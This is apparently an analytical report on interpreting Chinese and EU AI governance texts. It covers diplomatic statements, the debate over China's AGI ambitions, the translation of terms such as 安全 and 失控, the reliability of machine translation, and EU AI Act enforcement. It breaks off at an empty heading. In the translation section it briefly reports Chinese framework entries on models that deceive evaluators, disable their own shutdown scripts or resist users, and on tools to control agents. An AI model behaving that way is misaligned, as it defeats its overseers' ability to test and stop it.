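The CAC regularly publishes commentaries of this kind with new documents. It presumably wouldn't post one it thought wrong or embarrassing, so the commentary has more authority than the same article in an academic journal. But officials don't have to defend what an expert writes. If a foreign diplomat quoted the line about human survival in a negotiation, the CAC could reply that it was one scholar's opinion. The commentary should therefore rank just below a statement by a named CAC official.

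A good way to test such a commentary is to compare it with the next official text. Version 3.0 of the Framework gave loss of control more weight, so the expert was at least right about the direction of the change. An analyst would do better to cite version 3.0 now and use the commentary as background.

### Editorials and diplomats in September 2026

Amodei published his essay on slowing down on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it. The Global Times attacked it on Sunday. On Monday a China Daily editorial called the three men's statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before inviting anyone. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised fearmongering and "vicious competition" the same day, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global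 AI governance* (2026).

Guo sounded different on Tuesday. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said AI was developing so fast that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited version 3.0 of the Framework, published the day before, as part of China's own work on the problem.

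How much to read into this depends partly on the question he was answering, which the Chinese news site Guancha quotes in full. After the briefing, Bloomberg had asked for more detail on Monday's response and for China's view of risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. The ministry probably had time to draft its reply, which makes it better evidence of policy than an improvised remark. But the ministry spoke of AI getting out of control because a reporter had asked about risks, and the example in the question was misuse by people.

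According to Rao's headline, Beijing rejected American calls to slow down. In Xinhua's two accounts, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He objected to confrontation and to the idea that one country or company could solve the problem alone.

The editorials need to be read in the same way. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) carried a Reuters summary that included the most hostile phrases. In the Chinese text, which Beijing Daily reposted, Global Times is also hostile, but it concedes that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and that these are problems for all humanity. Its main complaint is that Amodei wanted to cut China off from chips first and negotiate later. It argues that pacing loses its point if China is shut out. A reader who saw only the English phrase "Cold War playbook" might conclude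 that the newspaper thinks the risks are invented.

China's state-owned outlets differ in authority. The official texts Xinhua publishes, such as readouts and full speeches, have the authority of whoever issued them, but its own commentaries have less. People's Daily is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and its formal commentaries stay close to the leadership's position. China Daily writes mainly for foreigners. The Global Times, which belongs to the People's Daily group, is a tabloid with a nationalist readership, and it often takes stronger positions than diplomats do.

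The foreign ministry's statements were a better guide to what China would do than the editorials, which might have led an analyst to expect China to refuse to talk. Two weeks later, Xi and Donald Trump agreed on a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the two governments had already agreed in May to start a dialogue.

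According to the White House, Trump and Xi also agreed at the summit to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". One government's account of what another has agreed to is weak evidence until the other confirms it. Even if Xi did agree, that would not show that he had accepted an American view of where AI is heading, because Trump's explanation for the change was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

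### When a minister can't deliver

In a democracy, an analyst also has to ask whether the speaker can get other people to agree. A British minister who wants a new law needs the support of the cabinet, a place in the government's programme and a majority in Parliament, which can change the bill. Peter Kyle promised an AI bill for 2025, but it never reached Parliament, and in September of that year the prime minister moved him to another department. His successor was not obliged to keep the promise.

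A minister's words can matter more once a bill is before Parliament, because since 1992 British courts have been able to use a minister's explanation of a bill to interpret ambiguous wording in the resulting Act.

### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Analysts have argued for years about whether China's government is trying to build AGI or mainly wants to spread existing AI through the economy. The answer affects whether a US slowdown would look safe and whether China would have any reason to join one.

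William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science policy at CSET, think the Chinese government is pursuing the same goal as American companies. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they said that Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after 通用人工智能, the Chinese term whose meaning is in dispute, and that both sides are "talking the same endgame". This is good evidence about vocabulary but much weaker evidence about the state's priorities, because a research institute and the State Council can use the same word with very different authority.

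The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* presents the most detailed case. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed Zhu's institute in 2020. In 2023 the city issued measures on general AI that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI, and more than 300 teams entered a national competition held there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering several kinds of AGI research.

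The article's best argument is that frontier research and wide adoption reinforce each other. Adoption brings in money and political support, while research reduces dependence on foreign technology. If that is right, someone who gives a speech about applications may still be interested in AGI.

The argument is weaker where it moves from cities and provinces to the national leadership. The Jamestown Foundation treats the April 2025 session as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although the term doesn't appear in the readout. It concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018 either. It also cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting on "general large models" (通用大模型) as evidence about AGI, but such a model could be an ordinary chatbot. The article also contradicts itself by quoting the phrase 通用人工智能 from the 2017 national plan and later stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

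By contrast, Rinehart (2025) argues in *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that Chinese policymakers care far more about adoption than about AGI. He cites the Politburo session's emphasis on applications and ChinaTalk's observation that most delegates at the legislature's 2024 meeting saw AGI as distant and detached from economic reality. Some had cheered for an AGI moonshot the previous year, when Zhu made his proposal, so the enthusiasm seems to have faded quickly.

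Helen Toner of CSET makes this argument more carefully. In the DigiChina forum, she pointed out that the readout doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or any of the big recent developments, including large language models, reasoning models and agents. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, which Toner took as another sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newer work. But she called the readout only a brief glimpse of the party's thinking and acknowledged that the leaders might not want to stress these subjects in public.

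The choice of lecturer can support a different conclusion. ChinaTalk's contributor noted that both experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its risks. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. A lecturer's research record is weak evidence for either conclusion.

Part of the disagreement arises because commentators quote different paragraphs. Rinehart quotes Xi on data, industry and applications, but not the paragraph where he calls for winning superiority in AI through breakthroughs in basic theory and chips. The Jamestown Foundation focuses mostly on that paragraph. ChinaTalk's contributor read the whole readout and found "a continuation of ambiguity", because Xi hadn't emphasised AGI but the plans to coordinate computing power and share data would also suit a push for it.

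China's national plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, encourages exploring paths towards 通用人工智能. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, and Johanna Costigan finds only this modest reference to AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets more immediate priorities, does not mention AGI. Neither do any of the four recommendations on AI in Xi's July speech.

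### From a mention to a race

Many claims that China is racing for AGI start from the fact that official documents mention AGI. That fact shows a race only if four more premises are also true.

| Premise | Evidence so far | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Official documents mention AGI | They do, locally since at least 2023 and in the new five-year plan | Already settled |
| The term means human-level AI | Disputed | Definitions in the documents themselves |
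| The documents speak for the national leadership | The five-year plan does; city and provincial measures mostly don't | A central document that gives a named ministry the task |
| The state backs the goal with unusual resources | Little public evidence | Budgets, and who gets time on the largest computing clusters |
| The state wants to get there first and would give up other things to do so | Almost none | A deadline, or exemptions from safety rules for the sake of speed |

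The evidence on resources is mixed. Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum on the five-year plan, notes that the government intends to explore building very large computing clusters, which would suit frontier training. It also wants to lower the cost of computing for small companies, which would suit adoption. Kristy Loke argued in the earlier forum that the government had chosen not to back selected AGI companies with its key resources. The evidence for an AGI project would be much stronger if officials reserved the new clusters for two or three laboratories training the largest models.

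The premise about a race is the weakest. The State Council's "AI+" Opinions set a numerical target and a date for adoption, but none of these documents sets a comparable target for AGI. The authorities also accepted a delay in 2023, when Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. That delayed products, not research, so it doesn't rule out a race inside the laboratories, but a government desperate to be first would probably have been less patient.

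Public evidence suggests that China's government pays for some AGI research and wants to keep the option open, but puts most of its visible effort into adoption and self-reliance. Chinese companies may be more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Geopolitechs warns that such remarks are often personal views, because companies may have no agreed definition of AGI. These remarks have even less authority as statements about the government's aims.

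A secret project is still possible. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese officials say so little about AGI that some foreigners wonder whether China is hiding something like the Manhattan Project. But secrecy on that scale tends to leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Chinese laboratories are still releasing the weights of some of their strongest models. If they stopped, and their leading researchers also stopped publishing, that would be a better reason to suspect a race than another document that mentions AGI in its title.

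## Translating the terms that carry the meaning

A Chinese document may mention AGI in one English translation but not in another. Translators render the usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, as "AGI", "general AI" or "general-purpose AI", and readers of these versions will form different ideas of what China wants. Two other terms are also ambiguous in English. 安全 can mean safety or security, and 失控 can describe an AI that escapes human control or a robot that malfunctions.

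### "AGI" or "general-purpose AI"

The 通用 in 通用人工智能 is an everyday word meaning "for general use", and is also the "General" in the Chinese name of General Motors. Hannas and Chang, the CSET researchers Kuo interviewed, trace the full term to Pei Wang, who proposed it for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because he thought people might misunderstand "GAI".

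Hannas and Chang conclude that the English and Chinese terms are interchangeable. That may well be true among AGI specialists, but officials took up the term later and may use it more loosely. In the English version of Yuan's article, a CSET translator instead chose "general purpose AI", with a note citing how Chinese writers usually use the term. CSET therefore hasn't settled on one translation.

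The State Council used the term 通用人工智能 in passing in its AI plan of July 2017, where a box of research topics includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* translates this phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The Jamestown Foundation translates the term as "general artificial intelligence", and High Capacity, a newsletter by the RAND researcher Kyle Chan, translates it as "AGI".

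A search for "AGI" or "general AI" in DigiChina's version of this item would find nothing. Someone who saw only Chan's wording might think the State Council had made AGI a research goal in 2017, although Chan thinks official texts usually mean something closer to general-purpose AI. The context supports his reading, because the item is about big data and its other topics include decision-making with incomplete information. The drafters were probably asking for mathematics that would work across many tasks.

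The next important use of the term was in the readout of a Politburo meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates the line as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", followed by calls for an innovation ecosystem and risk prevention. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, also use "general artificial intelligence" in their translated readout, but switch to "AGI" in the headline and commentary. In the subtitle, they ask whether the Politburo can solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend). A reader who saw only the headline would think Xi had given a speech about AGI, when the source was one sentence in the summary of an economic meeting.

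According to Heide, the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, quoted the Politburo's statement and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity go beyond a tool with many uses, but the definition doesn't require human-level ability. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued measures that used the same term and mostly concerned support for large models. The Politburo was therefore probably thinking of systems like ChatGPT, which had come out five months before the statement.

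The five-year plan of March 2026 includes the line 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general AI development paths". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls it the first since 2023, and warns that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily have the connotations of "AGI". But the same term, 通用人工智能, also appears in a research list in the 2017 plan. Trivium's claim holds only if one translates the term differently there or considers the list too minor to count.

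The plan's next sentence supports the modest reading. The planners call for developing 通用大模型 (general large models) alongside 行业专用模型 (specialised models for particular industries), so 通用 there means "general-purpose". But companies already sell general-purpose models, so it would be a little odd to "explore paths" to them. The text doesn't settle whether the planners meant something more ambitious or several routes for improving what exists.

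| Document | Neutral translation | Conclusion if it means AGI | Conclusion if it means general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Mathematical models and theories of general AI | AGI theory has been a national research topic since 2017 | Researchers should look for methods that work across many tasks |
| April 2023 readout | Attach importance to developing general AI | China's leaders have endorsed AGI | China's leaders have noticed ChatGPT and want Chinese equivalents |
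| March 2026 plan | Explore development paths for general AI | AGI is a state goal, though a tentative one | The state will support several routes to more versatile AI |

The 2026 line set off an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quoted the line in Chinese and English. Its author thought that half a sentence in a 140-page document suggested the planners didn't understand how important AGI was, but still found it concerning. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was probably a better translation. The author agreed that this changed things.

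After talking to the person who had pointed out the line, the author also argued that this five-year plan would commit state resources in a way the 2017 document, which wasn't a five-year plan, had not, because five-year plans usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted. The commenter still thought the phrase was ambiguous and didn't want to draw a conclusion from a machine translation alone.

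The argument about promotions is reasonable, but it concerns the plan's authority and can't show what the term means. If the planners meant general-purpose AI, provincial leaders who want promotion will support that. *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a LessWrong post about an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, raises a similar objection to the Jamestown Foundation, which relied heavily on documents containing 通用人工智能. According to the post, much of that evidence fits the general-purpose reading better.

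The safest translation is "general AI", with the Chinese in brackets, unless the meaning is clear from the document. It is fairly clear if the writer adds "AGI" in Latin letters or compares the technology with human abilities. It is also fairly clear if the writer contrasts 通用 with 专用 ("specialised"), in which case "general-purpose" is the better translation.

### Safety and security

In a note to its translation of China's policy on AI in manufacturing, CSET defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. The Chinese word 安全 covers both, so the translator chose "safety", "security" or "safety and security" for each occurrence.

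Both senses of 安全 appear on the cover of TC260's 2026 Framework. It is "safety" in the English title and part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's English name. In the list of risks, TC260 warns that a robot may injure someone because its model hallucinates or its hardware fails, which is a safety problem. It also warns that attackers can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving an AI instructions in ordinary language, which is a security problem.

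The English contents page uses "safety" for all the main categories of risk, including some that most English speakers would call security. Under "Inherent safety risks of AI", TC260 lists stolen model weights, poisoned training data and foreign governments cutting off chip supplies. A count of the "AI safety risks" in the Framework would therefore not be comparable with a count from a British or American list.

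English accounts of the earlier versions often used "security" instead of "safety". DataGuidance (2024) called version 1.0 the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework", although its summary refers to "AI safety risks". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) also uses "security", and its text begins with "ChatGPT said:", so it was evidently pasted from a chatbot without being proofread. Even China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, wrote about "AI security risks" when discussing version 2.0. A search for the official English title would miss some of these pages.

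Translating 安全 as "security" can also hide policies relevant to safety researchers. In May's Opinions on AI agents, the agencies support developing 安全与治理工具, which Sinocism translates as "security and governance tools". Their two examples are detecting adversarial inputs, which is security, and detecting abnormal behaviour. They also want the tools to help people intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant actions. That is close to what safety researchers call AI control, but someone skimming the English for "safety" would miss it.

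Sometimes the Chinese context doesn't show whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". At the end of chapter 11 of the five-year plan, the planners call for strengthening the rule of law, ethics, integrity and 安全 in science and technology. Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* uses "safety". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, uses "security". Either could be right, so "safety and security" would better reflect the ambiguity.

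German has the same problem, since Sicherheit means both safety and security. But the English version of the EU's AI Act is as authoritative as the German one, so a reader unsure which sense a German provision has can check the English, where the drafters had to choose. For example, the English version has "safety component" where the German has Sicherheitsbauteil. Readers of Chinese law can't make this check because it has no second authoritative version.

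Translation into Chinese can lose the distinction between safety and security too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a stronger focus on crime and national security. A Chinese translator who used 安全 for both words would give the old and new names the same translation.

### Runaway AI and malfunctioning robots

失控 literally means "lose control". It doesn't specify who has lost control or of what, so a translator often has to supply this from context. The subtitle of Sheehan and Singer's article on version 2.0 uses "loss of control over AI", which suggests that people are losing control of the technology as a whole. That fits only some uses of 失控.

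In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 uses the term in the larger sense in principle 1.5, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application and preventing loss of control"), which ends with a call to ensure that AI always remains under human control. In item 2.2.2(d), on groups of robots, 单体失控 means that a single unit has gone out of control. The item is concerned that one faulty unit in a warehouse, production line, group of connected vehicles or fleet of unmanned machines will set off a chain of accidents. "Malfunction of a single unit" would be a good translation, because "loss of control", without an explanation, could lead readers to think the item is about an AI takeover.

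Principle 1.5 also has a use that falls between the two, in the phrase 智能体行为失控 (agents' behaviour getting out of control). This could mean an agent that deletes the wrong files, or one that resists its user. A translator should probably keep "out of control" here so that the reader can see the phrase is vague.

Counting uses of 失控 is a poor way to measure official concern, because the count would include a faulty warehouse robot and miss some of the most alarming passages. When TC260 raises the possibility that AI could escape human control, it writes 脱离人类控制. Its entry on models that deceive evaluators and the box about models that disable their own shutdown scripts also describe the behaviour without using 失控.

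### When the official English differs from the Chinese

The Framework's official English text is a full translation, on pages 49 to 130 of the same file as the Chinese. Most readers abroad will use only the English, but the contents page alone shows that they should be careful.

TC260 divides the risks into three types, and the third is 衍生安全风险, risks that arise from AI's effects on the wider world. The term is translated as "secondary safety risks" in the heading of section 2.3, which describes them, and as "derivative safety risks" in the heading of section 3.3, which sets out the remedies. A reader could easily think these were two different types and look in vain for the remedies to the "secondary" risks. "Secondary" also suggests that the risks matter less, but 衍生 means only that they derive from something else, and TC260 includes AI escaping human control among them.

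Another heading has "managment" for "management", so it seems nobody proofread the contents page closely. These are probably accidents, but some of the differences in foreign policy documents form a pattern.

In *What's Lost in Translation?* (*Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022), the political scientist Sabine Mokry compared Chinese foreign policy statements with the government's own English translations. She took 91 speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019, selected the passages on China's world view, its foreign policy goals and the means of reaching them, and sorted the differences between the two versions into three types.

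| Type of difference | Chinese, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: same meaning | "international situation" | "world" |
| Degree: same meaning, different strength | "push forward the establishment of" a shared community | "build" a shared community |
| Substantive: different meaning | the UN is at the core of the "current" global governance system | "current" left out |

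More than half of the statements contained at least one difference, and almost half contained a difference of degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences of degree changed the intentions China signalled. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version signalled more ambitions at odds with existing international rules than the English did. In the report to the 2017 party congress, for example, the Chinese version describes accelerating the transformation of the global governance system, while the English version describes encouraging its evolution.

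The differences also depended on the kind of document. Every party congress report contained some, averaging three differences of degree, while most of Xi's domestic speeches contained none. This is awkward for analysts, because congress reports are the most authoritative documents in the Chinese system and the ones foreigners are most likely to read in translation.

Mokry's study is a limited guide to AI rules. She compared selected passages about foreign policy, where the government has an obvious reason to sound milder abroad. It has less reason to soften a technical standard. She also leaves the motives behind the differences to future research. Bell (2022), in *‘Translators and traitors’*, gives several possible explanations for differences in foreign ministry translations: the quality of the translations varies, some are edited paraphrases of what an official said, and the English is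 for different readers.

The same problem affects documents about domestic policy. Xinhua released an English version of the party leadership's October 2025 recommendations for the five-year plan. CSET's translation manager thought it lost much of the nuance, so CSET made its own heavily annotated translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

According to SCMP's *‘Never right’* (2025), Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, thinks Beijing's English translations are "never right" and has told colleagues to go back to the Chinese. Mokry's results show that "never" is an exaggeration, since a large minority of the statements she studied had no differences between the Chinese and English. But checking the Chinese is good advice for any sentence on which a conclusion depends.

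Replacing an official translation with an American one doesn't remove the risk. CSIS's *Translation Matters* argues that a State Department paper of November 2020 based important conclusions about China on one translation of some terms from 2013. The article recommends that experts routinely consult each other about key terms. A set of accurate translations can also give readers a skewed picture. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examined 335 Chinese texts and their translations in an archive run by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It argues that the archive shapes readers' view of China more through its choice of texts than through its wording. In AI policy, a translator who picked only documents that mention 失控 would make China look very worried, even if every sentence were translated correctly.

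### How careful translators work

A careful translator starts with a glossary, to translate each term the same way wherever it has the same meaning. A glossary would have prevented the confusion between "secondary" and "derivative". For words with several meanings, the glossary needs a rule for choosing between translations. CSET translates 强国 (literally "strong nation") as "world power" when it refers to geopolitics in general and as "powerhouse" when it refers to strength in one field, such as manufacturing. It has a similar rule for 大国, which it translates as "great power" or just "power", as in "S&T power".

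A glossary can also preserve a bad translation. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse* points out that Chinese officials long translated 宣传 as "propaganda", which is literal but sounds much worse in English than the government wanted. Entries for new technical terms need frequent review. According to DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’*, Chinese writers use both 智能体 ("intelligent entity") and 智能代理 ("intelligent agent") for AI agents, and one state think tank has used both in the same report. English readers lose nothing if both are translated as "agent", but anyone searching in Chinese has to try both terms.

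The next step is for someone other than the translator to compare the translation with the original, as ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires. Reading only the English isn't enough, because a mistranslation can still be fluent English.

Notes and the original text also let outsiders check a translation. CSET provides notes and puts the Chinese in brackets after important phrases, and Sinocism prints the whole Chinese text next to the English. Showing the Chinese takes almost no effort and is probably the most useful of these habits, since anyone who knows a little Chinese can see whether "AGI" translates 通用人工智能 or something else.

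Errors can survive even good translation procedures. New America's *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) was the first edition of the translation that DigiChina now hosts. Four named specialists produced it, an outside expert commented on it, and the translators gave an address for corrections. Yet DigiChina's text still has "common AI data models" where the Chinese has "mathematical models" (数学 is mathematics, 数据 is data). The plan is very long, and few readers in 2017 would have cared about that line, which became important only when people began to argue about AGI.

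### How far to trust machine translation

Current AI models can translate a Chinese policy document in minutes, usually fluently, which helps a lot when a small team is following several countries. But the fluency makes mistakes hard to spot.

Sinocism has also published the five-year plan, translated by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Its staff edited the translation of the Opinions on agents, but the plan is labelled only as translated and formatted by Claude, and it has some obvious errors. Comparing it with EUCLERA's version shows what can go wrong in either translation.

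| Chinese | Sinocism | EUCLERA | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence" | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" | Sinocism |
| 通用大模型 | "general large models" | "general-purpose large language models" | Sinocism |
| 论证建设超大规模智算集群 | "conduct demonstration and construction of" very large computing clusters | "feasibility studies" for building them | EUCLERA |

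In the first row, EUCLERA adds "actively", which makes the state sound more committed to general AI than it is. The Chinese also has no preposition where the translation has "towards", a word that favours the AGI reading because it suggests a destination nobody has reached yet. In the second row, EUCLERA adds "language", although large models can also work with images, video or robots.

Claude's mistake in the third row is the most serious. Dictionaries translate 论证 as "demonstrate", in the sense of proving a point, but in Chinese planning documents it normally means studying whether a project is justified. A reader of Claude's version would think the state had decided to build the clusters, but in the original, the state will first study whether to build them. Such clusters would suit frontier training, so the error could change an analyst's view of whether China is racing for AGI.

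In Sinocism's overview, Claude also added "Outline of Long-Term Goals to 2035" to the plan's title. The phrase isn't in the Chinese, but the previous five-year plan's title included goals for 2035, so Claude probably carried it over from there. Elsewhere it translated 吸气式发动机, air-breathing engines (the kind that jet aircraft use), as "intake-type engines".

Translations of Party slogans have a different weakness. Claude translates 两个确立 as the "two establishments", which is literal but means nothing to a newcomer. EUCLERA spells it out as establishing Xi's core position and the guiding role of his ideology. That is much more helpful, but readers can't tell that the original is a fixed slogan that officials repeat widely.

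Recent research on other difficult texts has also found that models translate the general meaning more reliably than the terms. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports experts' checks of three commercial models' translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. The models usually preserved the argument even when they got individual terms wrong, but serious errors were common in passages dense with technical terms. The study found that word frequency in surviving texts was a simple way to predict where such errors would occur. It advises non-experts not to use a single model's translation as evidence.

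In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), three experts reviewed translations of 150 passages by leading models. They had chosen the passages for their difficulty, so the study can't show how often models fail on ordinary ones. The errors included wrong words, missing subjects and objects, and pronouns that referred to the wrong person. Modern policy Chinese is much easier to translate than classical Chinese, but it also leaves out many subjects. If the Chinese reads only "strengthen testing", translating it as "companies must strengthen testing" adds a duty that isn't in the original, while "we will strengthen testing" assigns the work to the government.

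Legal terms are a weak point for other languages as well. *Towards English* (2026) tested a translation model on legal texts in English and Mizo, a language of north-east India, and scored the output by its overlap with a human translation. The model scored 34 on sentences with abbreviations, which it could copy, and about 20 on sentences with legal terms, for which it had to find a Mizo word. In 50 of the 230 segments with legal terms, it kept English words where the human translator had not. This was an older kind of model working with a language that has little training data, so its scores are weak evidence about Claude's Chinese. But the reason for the gap probably applies more widely, because choosing the right term requires knowing the law as well as both languages.

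An analyst could ask a second model to check the first. *SiniticMTError* (2025) tested three fairly small open models as judges of translations from English into Chinese and Cantonese. The models' scores correlated only weakly with those of human experts (below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement). The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably do better, but two models can still make the same mistake. If both were trained on English articles that translate 通用人工智能 as "AGI", their agreement on that translation doesn't show that it is correct.

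Machine translation is most dependable for comparing an official English version with the original. Mokry ran her Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL to see whether the results would reveal the differences she had found between the Chinese and the official English. Both tools revealed every difference of degree. DeepL revealed 97.4% of the substantive differences and Google Translate 94.7%, which would fit a total of 38 if DeepL missed one and Google Translate missed two. The difference both missed involved 大国, a word for which CSET has a special rule. The Chinese version of a 2019 policy paper describes China as a great power that suffered humiliation in the past, while the English version calls it just a country.

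These were ordinary tools from several years ago, so an analyst who doesn't read Chinese can do at least as well with a current model. But Mokry already knew where the differences were, and an analyst who doesn't would also have to work out which ones come from the tool's own errors.

It works well to have the model translate everything and a person who reads Chinese check the sentences that matter. Checking is easier if the user asks the model to keep key terms in Chinese, put any subject it has added in brackets, and avoid "shall" and "must" unless the original has an equivalent. Most documents then have perhaps five or ten sentences to check.

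That person can also explain what even a correct translation leaves out. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list* that machine translation can't show why officials chose a particular word. In the AI section of the five-year plan, planners want to "accelerate" breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, but only to "explore" paths for general AI. Claude translated both verbs correctly, but a reader used to Chinese plans would also know that "explore" is one of the weakest instructions officials can receive.

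## Whether a rule is enforced

Even a perfect translation of a binding rule doesn't show whether anyone enforces it. "Enforced" can mean at least four things: the rule is in force, an authority has the power to act on it, the authority has acted, or developers have changed what they do.

| Question | What an outsider can check | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule in force? | Start dates and transitional provisions in the official text | Older products may have longer to comply |
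| Can an authority act on it? | Powers in the law; staff and budget; announced grace periods | An authority may have a power it won't use |
| Has the authority acted? | Information requests, registers of approved services, penalty notices, court records | Authorities often publish only some of their actions |
| Have developers changed? | Release notes, safety reports, launch dates in different countries, missing features | Companies change products for many reasons |

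Italy's action against ChatGPT is a rare case in which every step of enforcement is easy to see. The EU's data protection law had applied since 2018, and the Italian regulator had the power to stop unlawful use of personal data. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. Four weeks later ChatGPT returned with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but OpenAI challenged the fine in court, which an analyst who read only the penalty notice would have missed.

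### The EU's new powers

The Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explained. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an analyst needs to know a model's release date before concluding that its developer is breaking the law.

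Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how a case can escalate. The Commission first asks the company for documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, require the company to correct problems, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

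Using these powers takes people who understand frontier models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and on tips from a confidential whistleblower tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The meeting suggests the office is taking these risks seriously, but it doesn't show that the office is enforcing the rules.

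Readers can spot some false reports by checking when the enforcement powers began. In June 2026, Daily AI Shots' *EU AI Act Delivers First Enforcement Actions* reported that the AI Office had fined three companies a total of €47 million over high-risk systems. The rules on high-risk systems didn't apply yet, and the office's powers over general-purpose models wouldn't begin for another two months. The page credits the story to Wired, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

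### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler is almost certainly right, because he represents model providers and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

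Reports also differ on how many companies received questions. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty companies had received questions on copyright. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the copyright group alone. But cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives "more than 30" as the total for both groups, which fits Virkkunen's figures, so Mondaq probably applied the total to one group.

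It is also a little unclear how binding the letters were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but requests about general-purpose models are binding. An outsider can't be sure without seeing the legal basis cited in the letters.

The copyright requests are good evidence of what developers had done. They went to around twenty companies that, a year after the duty began, had apparently not published the required summary of their training data and hadn't joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its summary. Some of the companies may have been relying on the later deadline for older models.

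### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

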